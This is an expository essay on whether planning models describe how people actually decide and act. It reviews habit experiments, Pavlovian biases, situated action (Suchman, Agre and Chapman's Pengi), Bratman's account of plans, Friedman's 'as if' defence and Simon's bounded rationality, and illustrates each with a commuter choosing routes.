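Other researchers doubt that the value-updating rule describes human learning even when rewards do matter. Anne Collins, whose argument Sensorimotor AI's *RL Debates 5* (2025) summarises, holds that people in simple learning tasks combine a small, fast working memory for what paid off with a slow habit that ignores outcomes. This mixture can look like model-free learning even though people aren't storing values. Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues (2026) used neural networks to find the best form for each part of a learning model, and fitted the result to a large set of human choices. The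 successful models needed several flexible memories of past events, which a single running estimate of reward can't provide. The commuter's table therefore illustrates how slow learning without a model can be, but the evidence doesn't support using it to forecast how a real person's preference would change from one trip to the next.

### Why are habits so hard to produce in the laboratory?

If repetition creates habits, experimenters should be able to create one by having people repeat an action. De Wit and colleagues tried five times between 2011 and 2016 and failed each time. In one experiment, students responded to signals by pressing a foot pedal to prevent a mild electric shock to the wrist on the same side. One group practised responding to each signal twice, and another group 33 times. The experimenters then disconnected the electrode on one wrist. Students pressed 74% less for that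 wrist and only 2% less for the other, and the longer training made no reliable difference.

Two of the other attempts repeated the only earlier experiment that had succeeded, in which people pressed keys for snacks and then ate one of the snacks until they tired of it. The groups with the longest training averaged about 8,600 and 11,400 presses over three days, but they turned away from that snack as readily as people with one day's practice. Every group continued to press somewhat for the unwanted snack, which may be a sign of habit, but more practice did not increase this pressing.

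Three days may be too short to form a habit. De Wit and colleagues cite a diary study in which a new habit took 66 days to form on average, and as many as 254 for some people. Participants in a laboratory are also paying attention, because someone has just told them what changed. Outside the laboratory, habits do seem to persist after an outcome loses its value. In a field experiment that de Wit and colleagues describe, people with a strong habit of eating popcorn at the cinema ate more of it there than people with weaker habits, even when it was stale. In a meeting room, the strength of their habit made no difference to how much they ate. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* (2023) reports that, in a game on people's own phones, longer training did make players less sensitive to the loss of an outcome's value, although the most engaged players,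 who had practised more, tended to stay goal-directed.

Alternatively, practice may create habits in the laboratory that people suppress before they show. Hardwick (2019) and three co-workers tested this with 22 people who learned to press one of four keys for each of four Phoenician letters. After 4,000 trials over four days, the experimenters swapped the keys for two of the letters. Participants learned the new arrangement in about 44 trials, hardly more than the 40 they needed when they had barely practised the old one, so by that measure the four days had produced no habit.

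The experimenters then controlled how much time participants had to prepare. Participants heard four evenly spaced tones and had to press a key on the last one. The letter appeared at an unpredictable moment up to 1.2 seconds before that tone. With less than 0.3 seconds, participants could only guess. Between roughly 0.3 and 0.6 seconds, they often pressed the old key, and with more time they mostly pressed the new one. After minimal practice, this temporary increase in old responses did not appear. Hardwick's team concluded that the letter makes the brain prepare the practised response quickly, and that the intended response replaces it a moment later if there is time.

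Several laboratories have repeated this finding, but it depends on the test. In *Does time pressure reveal habits?*, Rafei, Suddell and colleagues (2026) trained two groups for six days to contact four organisations, phoning some and cycling to others, for a character called Sam, who liked meeting people and being in nature. Then 28 participants learned that two organisations had swapped their preferred contact method. When these participants had the least time, they responded correctly on about 89% of trials with the unchanged organisations and 64% with the changed ones. The gap nearly closed when they had more time. The other 29 learned that Sam was bored with one of the two pleasures, so they should ignore the organisations that provided it. They held back on about 83% of those trials even when rushed, and extra time made little difference.

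The second group also shows how a devaluation test can misclassify planning as habit. Participants' memory of which organisation led to which pleasure fell from 93% correct on the first day to 79% after training, and those who remembered less made more presses that looked habitual. Someone who presses because they have forgotten what the press brings may be planning from a false belief. *The evaluation of devaluation* (Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that experimenters mistake goal-directed actions for habits when the outcome has not really lost its value for the participant. The other standard test reverses the rules so that responding prevents the reward. Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025) found that this test could not detect human habits either (*The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*).

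These experiments give modellers less reason to abandon planning models than the rat studies do, at least for choices that people have a few seconds to consider after hearing what has changed. They more strongly support the view that habits cause slips. A commuter who means to take the bridge but turns off at the old junction while talking to a passenger makes the same kind of error as Hardwick's participants. Experiments with only a few days of practice can't show whether twenty years on one road would also change what the commuter means to do.

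### The pull of reward and threat

Instinctive responses need neither a plan nor a history of repeating the action. Psychologists call them *Pavlovian* when a learned cue triggers them, after Ivan Pavlov, whose dogs salivated at signals of food. In an example from *Pavlovian impatience* (2024), someone has learned to refuse a drink to be well rested tomorrow, but the sight of the glass can still make them take a sip.

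Researchers measure this pull with go/no-go tasks, in which the right response is sometimes to press a button and sometimes to do nothing. *Acute stress selectively impairs learning to act* describes a version with 240 trials and four cues. At two of the cues, participants try to win money, by pressing at one and holding still at the other. At the other two, they try to avoid losing money, again with one cue for each response. They learn by trial and error which response each cue requires. The right response brings the better result 80% of the time, and the wrong one 20% of the time.

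The right response raises the chance of the better result by 60 percentage points at every cue. A planner with softmax noise should therefore do equally well with all four cues once it knows the odds, and so should a model-free learner. But in *Go and no-go learning in reward and punishment*, Guitart-Masip, Huys and colleagues (2012) found that people were much better at learning to press for a reward than to hold still for one. When they had to avoid a loss, they were better at learning to hold still than to press. A person who keeps pressing at the cue that rewards holding still wins on 20% of those trials instead of 80%.

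Simpler explanations don't account for this pattern. Someone who hates losing money has more at stake at both loss cues, whichever response they require, and someone who likes pressing buttons should do better at both cues that require a press. People also show the bias when they know what they are playing for. In the version of the task in *Decrease in decision noise from adolescence into adulthood* (2024), a green frame around the cue marks a chance to win and a red frame marks a threat of punishment.

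Guitart-Masip and colleagues account for the bias by adding a term to the value of pressing. Leaving aside a constant for general eagerness to press, the formula is:

$$W(\text{press})=Q(\text{press})+\pi V$$

W is the weight that pressing carries in the choice, Q is its learned value, V is the value of the cue (positive if it promises a reward and negative if it threatens a loss), and π is the strength of the instinct. The weight for holding still is just its learned value. Suppose a participant has begun to learn that holding still wins money, and values it at 0.5 against 0.3 for pressing. If V is 0.4 and π is 1, the weight for pressing is 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7, which is higher than the 0.5 for holding still. The participant then presses, gains little experience of holding still, and takes longer to learn how well it pays. The strength of the instinct varies from person to person, and *Interindividual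 differences in Pavlovian influence on learning are consistent* (2023) reports that these differences are stable, so a modeller could give each simulated person their own π.

A modeller could also keep the planner and build the bias into its utilities by assuming that people enjoy pressing when a reward is near and dislike it when a loss threatens. The planner would then reproduce the participants' mistakes, but only because those actions maximized its utility. The participants are trying to win as much money as they can, and the bias makes them worse at it.

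## Do plans control action, or do people mostly improvise?

People acting deliberately toward a goal may still work out most of what they do as they go along. If so, a planning model would misdescribe deliberate action as well as habit and instinct. The anthropologist Lucy Suchman made this argument in *Plans and Situated Actions* (1985), after studying office workers and machines at Xerox. She begins by comparing two ways of navigating at sea. A European navigator charts a course and tries to stay on it, while a navigator from Truk, in the Pacific, starts with a destination and steers by the wind, the waves and the stars. The Trukese navigator can point to his destination at any moment but can't describe his course. Suchman claims that all action is fundamentally like his, even when the person has a plan.

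### A photocopier built around plans

Suchman filmed people using a large photocopier for the first time, guided by a computer program. Users answered questions about the original and the copies they wanted, and the program selected a plan for that job and displayed its steps a few at a time. Sensors detected some of the users' actions, such as closing a cover, and the designers treated these as signs that users were following the plan. Some people worked in pairs, so their conversation showed what they thought they were doing. Suchman compared this with the small part of their behaviour that the machine could detect.

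The program chose the next instruction by working backwards from the last step of the plan until it found an unmet condition. This worked well when one pair restarted a job to make the copies smaller, because the program skipped the steps they had already done.

The same method failed when the pair tried again to make two-sided copies of a bound document. They had already made the unbound master copy that the job required, but they didn't change the job description because they were still copying the same document. The machine had no record of the master copy and displayed the instructions for making one. They opened and closed the device for bound documents, hoping the machine would count the step as done. Eventually they realised they had to describe the document as unbound.

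Other users ended up in a loop. The instruction was to close the "document cover", but they closed the whole device for bound documents, which returned the machine to an earlier state. The instruction to open the device then reappeared, and some users mistook it for the next step.

Users could also see an error where there was none, or miss a real one. One pair wanted five copies and thought something had gone wrong when they got one, but the machine was still making the master copy. Another pair put only the first page of a longer document into the feeder and received four copies of it. The sensors had detected paper in the feeder and the users had pressed Start, so the machine moved on to the next instruction, which seemed to confirm that all was well.

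Suchman compares the machine's access to its users with looking through a keyhole. In the terms of a planning model, the machine's *state* left out facts that mattered. The machine could fail to distinguish a pair who had finished their master copy from a pair who had not started one. A designer could fix some of this with a better memory or more sensors, without giving up planning.

The users often behaved like planners with false beliefs. The pair who wanted five copies compared the result with what they had expected, and asked what to do about the difference. Suchman chose to study beginners, whose difficulties reveal work that is hard to see in experienced users, and she did not count how often people planned. Her study is good evidence that a machine can't work out what people are doing just by assigning them a plan, but much weaker evidence that the people had no plans.

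### Plans as resources

Suchman argues that a plan is one of the resources people use while acting and does not determine what they do. Her example is a shopping list, which specifies what to bring home but not which aisle to visit first or how to choose between two brands of butter. Plans have to be vague because nobody can foresee every circumstance. When people later describe what they did, they leave out most of the improvisation, so the plan seems to have controlled more than it did.

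Suchman also argues, drawing on the sociologist Harold Garfinkel, that people often don't know in advance what they want. They come across something they like and then describe it as what they were after all along. This is a more serious problem for a planning model, which needs utilities before it can compare actions. But Suchman doesn't estimate how often people do this.

The computer scientists Philip Agre and David Chapman developed the idea of plans as resources by comparing plans with directions given to another person. In an informal test described in *What are plans for?* (1988), they gave three people a single sentence of directions from Agre's flat in Boston to the subway, about three blocks away. The directions left out a detour round a fence and the need to cross one of the streets, and they named a street that had no sign near the junction. All three people found the station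 because they could fill the gaps by looking around and using what they knew about streets.

Agre and Chapman also filmed people playing video games together. When one player shouted "Turn left!", the other usually didn't turn left at once. There might be no doorway yet, in which case a program that executed "turn left" literally would walk into a wall, or there might be a monster on the right to shoot first. One player went past the turning to collect an energy pod and then came back.

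These examples show that a plan can be useful even when it leaves a great deal out. The three visitors would have struggled to find the station without the directions. A modeller has to decide how much detail the simulation needs. A simulation that only has to predict whether a commuter takes the bridge can ignore how the commuter improvises between lanes.

### How Pengi chose its moves

Agre and Chapman (1987) go further in *Pengi*, arguing that improvisation comes before any planning, because people continually decide what to do now. They grant that people often make and follow plans. To show how much an agent could do without plans, they built Pengi, a program that plays the video game Pengo. The player controls a penguin in a maze of ice blocks, chased by bees that can kill it. Either side can kick a block, which slides in a straight line and kills whatever it hits.

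Spector's course notes, *Situated Activity*, illustrate the approach with two rules: run away when something is chasing you, and kick through a wall if you run into one. Applying these rules in a changing maze can produce a long sequence of running and kicking, although neither rule mentions repetition.

Pengi's rules refer to things by their present role in the game, such as "the bee I am chasing", rather than by a permanent name for each bee. If another bee takes that role, the same rule applies to it. The program checks the screen for arrangements that suggest a move. If a block beside the penguin is in line with a bee and nothing is in between, Pengi kicks the block. If the block is nearby but not beside the penguin, Pengi moves the penguin towards it.

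Agre and Chapman work through a harder case, in which no block is in line with the bee, but kicking one block to the right would make it stop against another, in line with the bee. A conventional planner would list four steps: go to the left of the block, kick it, go to the top of it, and kick it again. Pengi recognises the arrangement and sends the penguin to the left of the block. After the first kick, it detects a block in line with the bee and sends the penguin to it. It makes the final kick because that is likely to kill the bee. It keeps no record that this is step four, so it has no list to repair if the bee wanders off halfway through.

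Pengi shows that a purposeful sequence of actions is not proof of a plan. Agre and Chapman acknowledge that its moves could be the same as a planner's. Pengi closely resembles an agent with a stored policy, except that its designers wrote the policy by imagining common situations in advance instead of calculating it with Bellman's equation. Pengi also looks ahead in a limited way, since its visual checks pick out arrangements that predict where a block will go.

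The game suits this approach because everything that matters is on the screen. Agre and Chapman had only partly built the program, and it did silly things in situations they had not provided for. They say that many other activities require plans and that a harder version of the game might too. In *Penguins Can Make Cake*, Chapman states the more radical view that plans are not necessary for activity and may not be useful in it.

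### Skilled coping

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who served on Suchman's thesis committee, reached a similar view by describing what skilled action is like for the person doing it. Suchman quotes his discussion of a blind man with a cane. The man notices the cane's weight and length when he examines it, but when he walks with it he notices the kerb instead, and if all goes well he may not notice even that. He stops to deliberate only when something goes wrong. Dreyfus thought that experts generally act this way, while beginners depend on rules. The fire commanders, who recognised what to do without comparing options, fit this account. But Dreyfus's evidence covers only what people are aware of. When a driver steers round a bend without thinking about the wheel, the brain still turns the sight of the bend into arm movements, and introspection can't reveal how.

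### Symbols without awareness

In *Situated Action*, Vera and Simon (1993) defended the older view that thinking consists of operations on symbols. They define a symbol as a pattern in a brain or computer that stands for something and can affect what the system does. A driver could respond to a bend by following the rule "if the road curves left, turn left". The driver need not be aware of the rule, but something has to recognise the curve before the rule can apply. By their definition, Pengi's "bee I am chasing" is also a symbol, even though it stands for different bees at different times.

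They support the argument with the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. One program plans the solution by first setting the goal of moving everything above the largest disk, and it keeps a list of unfinished goals in memory. Another program checks the pegs before each move. It finds the largest disk that is not yet on the target peg and tries to move it there. If another disk is in the way, it tries to move that one to the spare peg, and so on until it finds a move it can make.

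With three disks, the second program starts with the goal of moving the largest. The middle disk blocks that move and the smallest disk blocks the middle one, so the program moves the smallest to the target peg. When it checks the pegs again, the middle disk is free to go to the spare peg. The program never stores a list of moves, so it can carry on if somebody rearranges the disks. It improvises in Agre and Chapman's sense, but every step uses symbols and rules.

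Vera and Simon report that people new to the puzzle often use versions of this method, and tend to move towards planning whole stacks as they improve. Dreyfus's account of expertise would suggest the opposite. The result shows that practice can make people plan more, but it may not extend to driving or conversation, because the puzzle is small and predictable and so rewards planning.

Vera and Simon also object to Suchman's canoeing example. In the 1987 book based on her thesis, she says that a canoeist plans a course through rapids but effectively abandons the plan when the currents take over. Vera and Simon answer that a sensible plan includes a rough route and ways of getting back to it, and keeps the canoeist away from places where quick reactions would not be enough. They point out that Suchman partly concedes this on the same page by allowing that the plan may set the starting conditions.

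This reply matters for planning models because Suchman's criticism applies best to plans made of fixed steps. An agent with a full policy already has a next move if it leaves its intended path. Like the Trukese navigator, it has an objective and responds to its current situation.

Vera and Simon cite a robot vehicle, Navlab, that combined both kinds of control. A neural network trained on human driving could follow a road, but it could not direct the vehicle to turn left to reach a destination. That required a map and a planned route.

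### What the exchange settled

Vera and Simon had read Suchman as denying that plans have any causal effect on action. She replied in the same journal issue, in *Response to Vera and Simon's situated action* (Suchman, 1993). Her thesis supports a weaker reading, in which plans are among the circumstances people use as they act, but action can't be reduced to plans. It also treats making and interpreting plans as activities to study in their own right. On the weaker reading, a canoeist's planned route can affect how they paddle without specifying each stroke.

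In *Situated Action*, a rejoinder to Vera and Simon, the computer scientist William Clancey (1993) questions the word "symbol" further. People write symbols down, reread them and argue about what they mean. A neural process does not work like that just because a scientist can describe it with symbols. Clancey complains that Vera and Simon's definition covers vending machines, cats and people alike, and asks what it then explains. He accepts that people make plans and that symbolic models can describe and even generate patterns of behaviour, but he objects to treating the model as the mechanism. He proposes instead that perception and movement organise each other in the brain without stored descriptions, and calls this a highly simplified set of hypotheses.

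Vera and Simon were right that acting without a plan doesn't mean acting without representations or rules. But they were right largely because their definition was broad, and it leaves open which representations people use. Clancey was right that a successful simulation can't settle that question. None of them measured how often people look ahead before acting, so the exchange can't show whether people choose routes, jobs or meals by planning.

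### Plans as partial commitments

The philosopher Michael Bratman offers a middle position in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987). People don't have time to reconsider everything at every moment, and they need to coordinate with others and with their own later actions, so they settle some questions in advance and leave the details open. Someone who plans to drive to a meeting on Friday doesn't need to decide today where to park.

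A plan of this kind is a commitment as well as a prediction. It raises further questions, such as when to leave, and rules out conflicting options, such as lending the car to a friend on Friday. The person is also reluctant to reconsider it. They can still change their mind if the meeting moves or the car breaks down, but a slightly better use of Friday morning is not always a good enough reason to reconsider.

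This gives a different prediction about the commuter and the bridge. Suppose the commuter decides each Sunday how to travel that week, and hears about the bridge on Monday. The planner in the earlier example switches the next morning. A commuter with Bratman's kind of plan might not reconsider just to save six minutes, and so might switch the following week. If the old road closed on Tuesday, though, the same commuter would reconsider immediately. The delay would look like habit for a few days, but it would end at the next review, even without any practice on the new road.

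Bratman mainly argues about what limited agents need, so his argument doesn't show how firmly real people stick to their plans. A modeller still has to choose what makes the agent reconsider. If the agent reconsiders too readily, committing to a plan saves it no effort, and if it hardly ever reconsiders, it will carry on with plans that no longer make sense.

### Agents with ready-made plans

Computer scientists turned these ideas into *belief-desire-intention* (BDI) agents. An agent's beliefs describe its situation, its desires are the outcomes it would like, and its intentions are the plans it has committed itself to. In a typical design, the programmer supplies a library of plans, each with a trigger, conditions for its use and a list of steps. When something happens, the agent finds the plans with a matching trigger, checks their conditions against its beliefs, and adopts one that fits.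 A step may itself be a goal, such as "find a parking space", and the agent chooses a plan for it only when it reaches that step. This leaves the details open, much as Bratman describes. If a plan fails, the agent can try another from the library.

The agent does not usually work out new plans or compare their expected utilities. Agre and Chapman noticed this early, when they discussed a group of "reactive" planners that included work by Michael Georgeff and Amy Lansky, who helped develop this kind of agent. They wrote that most of these systems resembled the half of a planner that carries out plans, together with a library of plans that came from elsewhere.

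Tina Balke and Nigel Gilbert report in their survey *How Do Agents Make Decisions?* (2014) that most BDI implementations also do not deliberate about intentions. The agent doesn't weigh which commitments to take on or when to reconsider them, so these implementations leave out much of what Bratman wanted plans to do. Such an agent behaves much like a set of if-then rules, even though its designer describes it in terms of beliefs and intentions. For example, a BDI commuter whose plan library contains only a plan for the old road can believe that the bridge is open and want to get to work sooner, yet never cross it.

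## Can a planning model predict people who do not plan?

A planning model could predict what people do even if none of them plan. The economist Milton Friedman gave the best-known argument for this in *The Methodology of Positive Economics* (1953). He held that the only relevant test of a theory is whether it correctly predicts what it is meant to explain. He rejected the objection that a theory's assumptions are unrealistic, because no theory's assumptions are fully realistic.

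Friedman's main example is an expert billiards player. We could predict the player's shots very well if we supposed that the player judged every angle exactly, solved the equations for the best path and sent the ball along it. Nobody believes players do this. We trust the predictions because a player who couldn't get much the same results in some other way would not be an expert. He thought that firms similarly behave *as if* they knew all their costs and calculated the most profitable output. Their decisions might really come from "habitual reaction, random chance, or whatnot". Firms whose habits happen to be profitable grow, and the others lose money and eventually close.

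On this view, planning models describe the choices people eventually settle on, even if critics are right about how people make them. This defence works only if something pushes behaviour towards the optimum and has had time to do so.

### What pushes people towards the optimum?

Friedman's billiards player learns by practising thousands of shots on nearly identical tables and seeing within seconds where each ball goes. Kahneman and Klein set similar conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. A driver who alternates between two roads also gets quick feedback, but someone choosing a pension may do it only once and find out thirty years later whether the choice was good. Friedman's example is also about experts, who by definition have learned, whereas a simulation of a town has to include people who never became good at what they do.

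People can imitate others instead of learning from experience, as when a new resident copies a neighbour's route to work. But imitation spreads only what somebody is already doing, and it helps only if people can tell who is doing well. Helbing and Balietti point out that people sometimes uphold norms that none of them like.

Friedman's argument applies better to long-established firms than to people. Competition removes badly run firms, but a household that overpays for electricity does not go out of business. Even among firms, competition favours the best of the existing rivals, all of which may be far from the optimum. If every bakery in town sets its prices by adding 30% to its costs, none will lose customers to a bakery that has calculated the ideal price.

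All of these processes also take time. Another of Friedman's examples is that leaves grow as if each one sought the most sunlight and could move at once to any free position. This correctly predicts that leaves are usually denser on a tree's south side. It also predicts that the leaves will rearrange themselves immediately if a neighbouring tree falls, but the tree actually needs several seasons to fill the gap. The prediction is accurate before the fall and again years later, but not while the tree is adjusting. Policy simulations are usually about this period of adjustment, because people use them to find out what a new tax or road will do.

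Friedman describes a similar failure later in *The Methodology of Positive Economics*. He expected that treating cigarette firms as perfect competitors would let economists predict how a cigarette tax affects retail prices. But when costs rose under government price controls during the Second World War, the same model implied that the firms would produce fewer cigarettes. They produced many more, presumably to protect their market share and their brands. These firms may well have been planning, so the mistake was about competition and not about how they made decisions. Still, a model that works in ordinary conditions can fail under a new policy. Friedman accepted that a theory has to specify when it works, and he thought the weakest part of economics was its account of how the economy adapts to changed conditions.

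### Simon's reply

Herbert Simon thought Friedman was wrong about which claims economists can check. *Testability and Approximation* (Simon 1963) separates the theory of the firm into three claims: (1) business people want to maximise profits, (2) they can and do work out how, and (3) market prices and quantities are the ones that maximise profits. Friedman held that the first two could be false as long as the third was true. Simon replied that nobody has observed that the third is true, because an economist is no better than a firm at finding the most profitable position. The survival argument has the same problem, since nobody can identify which firms are maximising. But researchers can watch people make decisions, and Simon judged the evidence to be heavily against the second claim. He wanted economists to replace the false assumptions with tested ones and build a new theory of markets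 from those.

A planning model can correctly predict the behaviour of people who do not plan. A defender of Friedman could cite the theory's many correct predictions, such as that people buy less of something when its price rises. Simon (1978), in *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, replies by citing Gary Becker, an economist who favoured the classical theory but showed that many decision rules lead to the same result. Suppose that each shopper has £10 and divides it at random between apples and bread. On average they spend £5 on apples, which buys five apples at £1 each, but only two and a half at £2. Demand halves although no shopper has compared anything, so the fall is not evidence that anyone is optimising.

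Cases where the theories differ are more informative. Simon gives the example of top executives' pay, which rises with the logarithm of company size. A simple behavioural model explains this by assuming that custom fixes the ratio of a manager's pay to that of immediate subordinates. Economists could derive the same pattern from profit maximisation only by adding special assumptions about how managerial ability is distributed. Simon accepted that the classical theory might do well in stable economies near competitive equilibrium, but thought it had never dealt satisfactorily with uncertainty.

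Evidence about how people decide is useful even to a modeller who cares only about predictions. Hausman (1992), in *Why Look Under the Hood?*, compares a theory to a used car. A buyer who only wants the car to run well should still open the bonnet, because a test drive is a small sample of how the car will perform. Checking the engine matters most if the buyer will drive the car in new conditions. Some faults will not matter, such as a broken air conditioner in Alaska. Similarly, a modeller who wrongly assumes that commuters add up minutes in their heads may still predict their routes well, but wrongly assuming that they all hear about a new bridge could make the forecast wrong.

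### What if the optimum is too hard to find?

Friedman's billiards player reaches the optimum without doing the mathematics, but for some problems there may be no practical way to reach it. Someone with five errands can do them in 120 different orders. Ten errands have about 3.6 million orders, and a computer checking a billion orders a second would need 77 years to check every order of twenty. Better methods shorten the search, but finding the shortest round trip is *NP-hard*, which means that no method can solve every large case in a reasonable time, assuming a conjecture that most computer scientists accept. According to *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation* (Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues, 2020), choosing the action with the highest expected utility is also NP-hard in general.

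The cognitive scientists Nick Chater and Mike Oaksford answer much as Friedman would. They argue that people can behave well without calculating the best thing to do, just as birds fly without knowing aerodynamics. Van Rooij, Wright and colleagues (2014), in *Rational analysis, intractability, and the prospects of 'as if'-explanations*, consider five things it could mean to say that people act "as if" they made such calculations. They conclude that none of the five removes the difficulty that the calculations can take too much computation to be feasible.

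No known kind of computing, including neural networks and quantum computers, can solve NP-hard problems efficiently, so it doesn't help if the brain calculates unconsciously or uses some physical process that we would not normally call calculation. Evolution or long practice might have stored the answers in advance, but not for situations that nobody has met before. If people use a shortcut instead, its answers must differ from the optimum in some cases, and in those cases a modeller should predict the shortcut's answer. An approximation guaranteed to be close would be more useful, but for many common problems of inference, finding one is just as hard, as Davis notes in *Rational representations of uncertainty*.

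This argument has little force against small models. A commuter with two roads can easily find the faster one. The problem gets harder as the modeller adds detail. Twenty yes-or-no facts about a situation give about a million states, forty give about a trillion, and solving Bellman's equation requires a value for each state. Van Rooij and colleagues accept that people may solve restricted versions of a hard problem, and that researchers may use an intractable model as a temporary working hypothesis. An optimal model can also serve as a benchmark. *Closing the Loop in Cognitive Science* (Fleig-Goldstein, 2026) suggests that systematic differences between the optimum and what people do can reveal unknown limits on their thinking.

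The argument doesn't automatically favour simple rules either. If people have a set of rules that suits their environment, some process must have selected it. Rich and colleagues prove that finding such a set is intractable in general, so anyone who credits evolution must still explain how evolution found one.

### Does behavioural economics keep Friedman's defence?

Behavioural economists set out to make the assumptions of economics more realistic. In *As-If Behavioral Economics*, Berg and Gigerenzer (2010) argue that many of them only add terms to the utility function and still assume that people maximise it. One of their examples is prospect theory, Kahneman and Amos Tversky's model of choices between gambles, in which a person adjusts every probability and outcome, multiplies each adjusted outcome by its adjusted probability, adds up the results, and picks the gamble with the highest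 total. This takes more work than calculating an ordinary expected utility. David Laibson's model of impulsiveness gives extra weight to the present, but his consumers still compare every spending plan they could afford. Berg and Gigerenzer argue that nobody could defend such models as descriptions of thought, so their supporters can only claim that people behave as if the models were true.

The added parameters also make it easy to confuse fitting old choices with predicting new ones. In a set of 100 choices between gambles, a later version of prospect theory matched 99% of the majority's choices when researchers picked the parameters that best fit those choices. With parameters taken from an earlier study, it predicted only 75%. The priority heuristic, a rule that compares gambles on one feature at a time and has no parameters to adjust, predicted 85%.

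Gigerenzer helped devise the priority heuristic, so this is not a neutral comparison. Predicting 85% of choices also doesn't show that people use the rule. Moscati (2024), in *Behavioural and heuristic models are as-if models too*, argues that the steps in heuristic models are also too demanding for real people, but considers as-if modelling legitimate. If Moscati is right, behavioural economists and their critics both have to rely on how well their models predict new choices.

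### Every action maximises some utility

A modeller who can choose the utilities freely can make a planner fit any behaviour. If the modeller assigns a utility of 1 to whatever the person did and 0 to everything else, the planner will reproduce the whole record. If a commuter stays on the old road after a bridge opens, we can say that the commuter likes the old road, and if the commuter switches, we can say that the commuter wanted to save time. We can't use either explanation to predict what the commuter will do next. Friedman would not have accepted such a fit as a defence of planning models, since he wanted predictions that could turn out false and warned economists against retreating into tautology.

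Berg and Gigerenzer see this circularity in Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt's model of fairness. The model adds two terms to a person's utility, one for having less than others and one for having more. In the *ultimatum game*, one player proposes how to divide some money, and if the other rejects the offer, both get nothing. People often reject low offers. The model represents this by giving the two terms some weight, then explains the rejections by the preferences those weights stand for.

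A modeller can avoid this circularity by estimating the weights from one set of choices and using the same weights to predict another. Berg and Gigerenzer cite Ken Binmore and Avner Shaked's complaint that Fehr and Schmidt used very different values for different data sets. A modeller of commuters could estimate the value of a saved minute from what drivers pay to use a toll road, then predict how many will take a new bridge. If the prediction fails, adding a fondness for the old road to the model would be reasonable only if it also predicted something else, such as how much drivers would pay to keep that road open.

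### Habit as a taste

Economists have also put habit itself into the utility function. In a common version, satisfaction depends on how far current consumption exceeds a standard set by past consumption:

$$U_t=u(c_t-hX_t)$$

Here c is what the household consumes now, X is its stock of past consumption, and h is the strength of the habit. In the simplest case, X is last week's consumption.

Suppose h is 0.6 and a household has been spending £100 a week. Its habit takes up £60, so its satisfaction depends on the remaining £40. Its income then falls permanently, and it can afford only £80 a week. If it cuts its spending at once, the remainder drops to £20 in the first week, then recovers to £32 as the household gets used to spending less. If it has some savings, it can avoid this drop by keeping the remainder at £32 throughout. It then spends £92 in the first week, £87 in the second and £84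 in the third, approaching £80 over time. This uses £30 of its savings in total.

The household is planning, although its slow adjustment looks like a habit in the psychologist's sense. It knows that each purchase raises the standard for next week and takes this into account. Becker and Kevin Murphy applied the same idea to addiction in 1988. In their model, smokers cut down as soon as they learn that cigarettes will cost more next year, because smoking less now makes it easier to smoke less later. A smoker who lights up out of habit when coffee arrives would not respond to next year's price.

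A planning model in which past consumption increases appetite makes testable predictions, and it offers an explanation of why people find it hard to lower their standard of living. It is worse at explaining actions triggered by cues. It can't explain why a strong popcorn habit made people eat more at the cinema but not in a meeting room, since past consumption should increase their appetite in both places. A modeller could add a special taste for popcorn in cinemas, but that would only restate the result without explaining it.

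### The Lucas critique

A modeller who finds planners unrealistic might instead measure how people respond to events and build those responses directly into the simulation. Robert Lucas gave the main argument against this in 1976. Economists had been forecasting the effects of policies with equations fitted to past behaviour. Lucas pointed out that this behaviour depended partly on what people expected the government to do. A new policy changes those expectations, so the old equations may not predict its effects.

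Suppose households have spent 90% of every increase in income, in a period when most increases were permanent. The government then sends each household a single payment of £1,000. A rule fitted to the households' past spending predicts that each will spend £900 of it in the first year. A planner that knows the payment will not be repeated might spend about £50 a year for twenty years. The planner has the same tastes as before but different beliefs about future income, so it can work out a new response.

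Machine learning predictions have a similar problem. *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models* (2021) reports that neural networks trained on enough data predict risky choices better than the best theories from psychology and economics. But predicting choices in a new kind of situation still requires knowing the causal principles behind those choices.

Lucas showed that fitted rules can fail after a policy changes, but a planning model may fail too. Its utilities are also estimated from past behaviour, and if they differ from one data set to the next, as Binmore and Shaked complained, they may not hold under a new policy either. Households may also fail to notice that a payment is temporary, or spend it anyway because they are short of cash.

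The planning model's other weakness is that it doesn't predict how quickly people adjust to a change. Lucas's argument is about how people behave once they have understood a new policy, and has little bearing on how long they take to understand it. If a bridge opens without notice, the model's forecast will be poor at first and improve as drivers discover the new route. To forecast the first year, a modeller needs to know how quickly people learn about the change, and neither the fitted rule nor the utility function contains that information.

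## Does a planner with limited foresight and effort fit people better?

Modellers who find the full planner unrealistic can keep it but limit its time, information and computing power. Economists and psychologists call choice under such limits *bounded rationality*, an idea that owes most to Herbert Simon. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Simon saw no evidence that people make, or could make, the full planner's calculations when a choice is at all complex.

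### Taking the first option that is good enough

Simon's alternative sorts outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory ones, with the person's *aspiration level* as the dividing line. The fire commanders who took the first workable action were satisficing in this sense. For a simulated agent, the procedure is:

1. Set an aspiration level.
2. Examine one option.
3. If it reaches the level, take it and stop looking.
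4. If it falls short, examine the next one. After several failures, lower the level or search more widely.

The level also rises when good options turn out to be easy to find.

Satisficing can take far less work than finding the best option. Simon estimated that sixteen moves in the middle of a chess game, eight by each player, can unfold in about 10²⁴ ways. When he looked for a clearly good move instead of the best one, he had to examine fewer than 100 lines of play in each of two positions.

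Suppose the commuter is content with any drive under 35 minutes. The usual road takes 30, so the commuter never looks for another, even though the route over the bridge takes only 24. If roadworks then lengthen the usual drive to 40 minutes, the commuter starts looking, tries the bridge and keeps using it after the roadworks end, because 24 minutes is also under 35. The habit learner described earlier would respond more slowly. Its stored value for the bridge route is still −45, so even after learning that the old road takes 40 minutes, it would choose that road on 92% of mornings at first.

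The weakness of this account is its choice of a 35-minute limit. With a limit of 28 minutes, the commuter would have started looking years ago, so a modeller who picks the limit after seeing what people did can explain either result. Simon offered only what he called a vague principle for how the limit changes, and by that principle a commuter who has met it easily for years should have lowered it. The result also depends on the order in which people examine options, and Simon admitted that no theory predicted that order for chess players.

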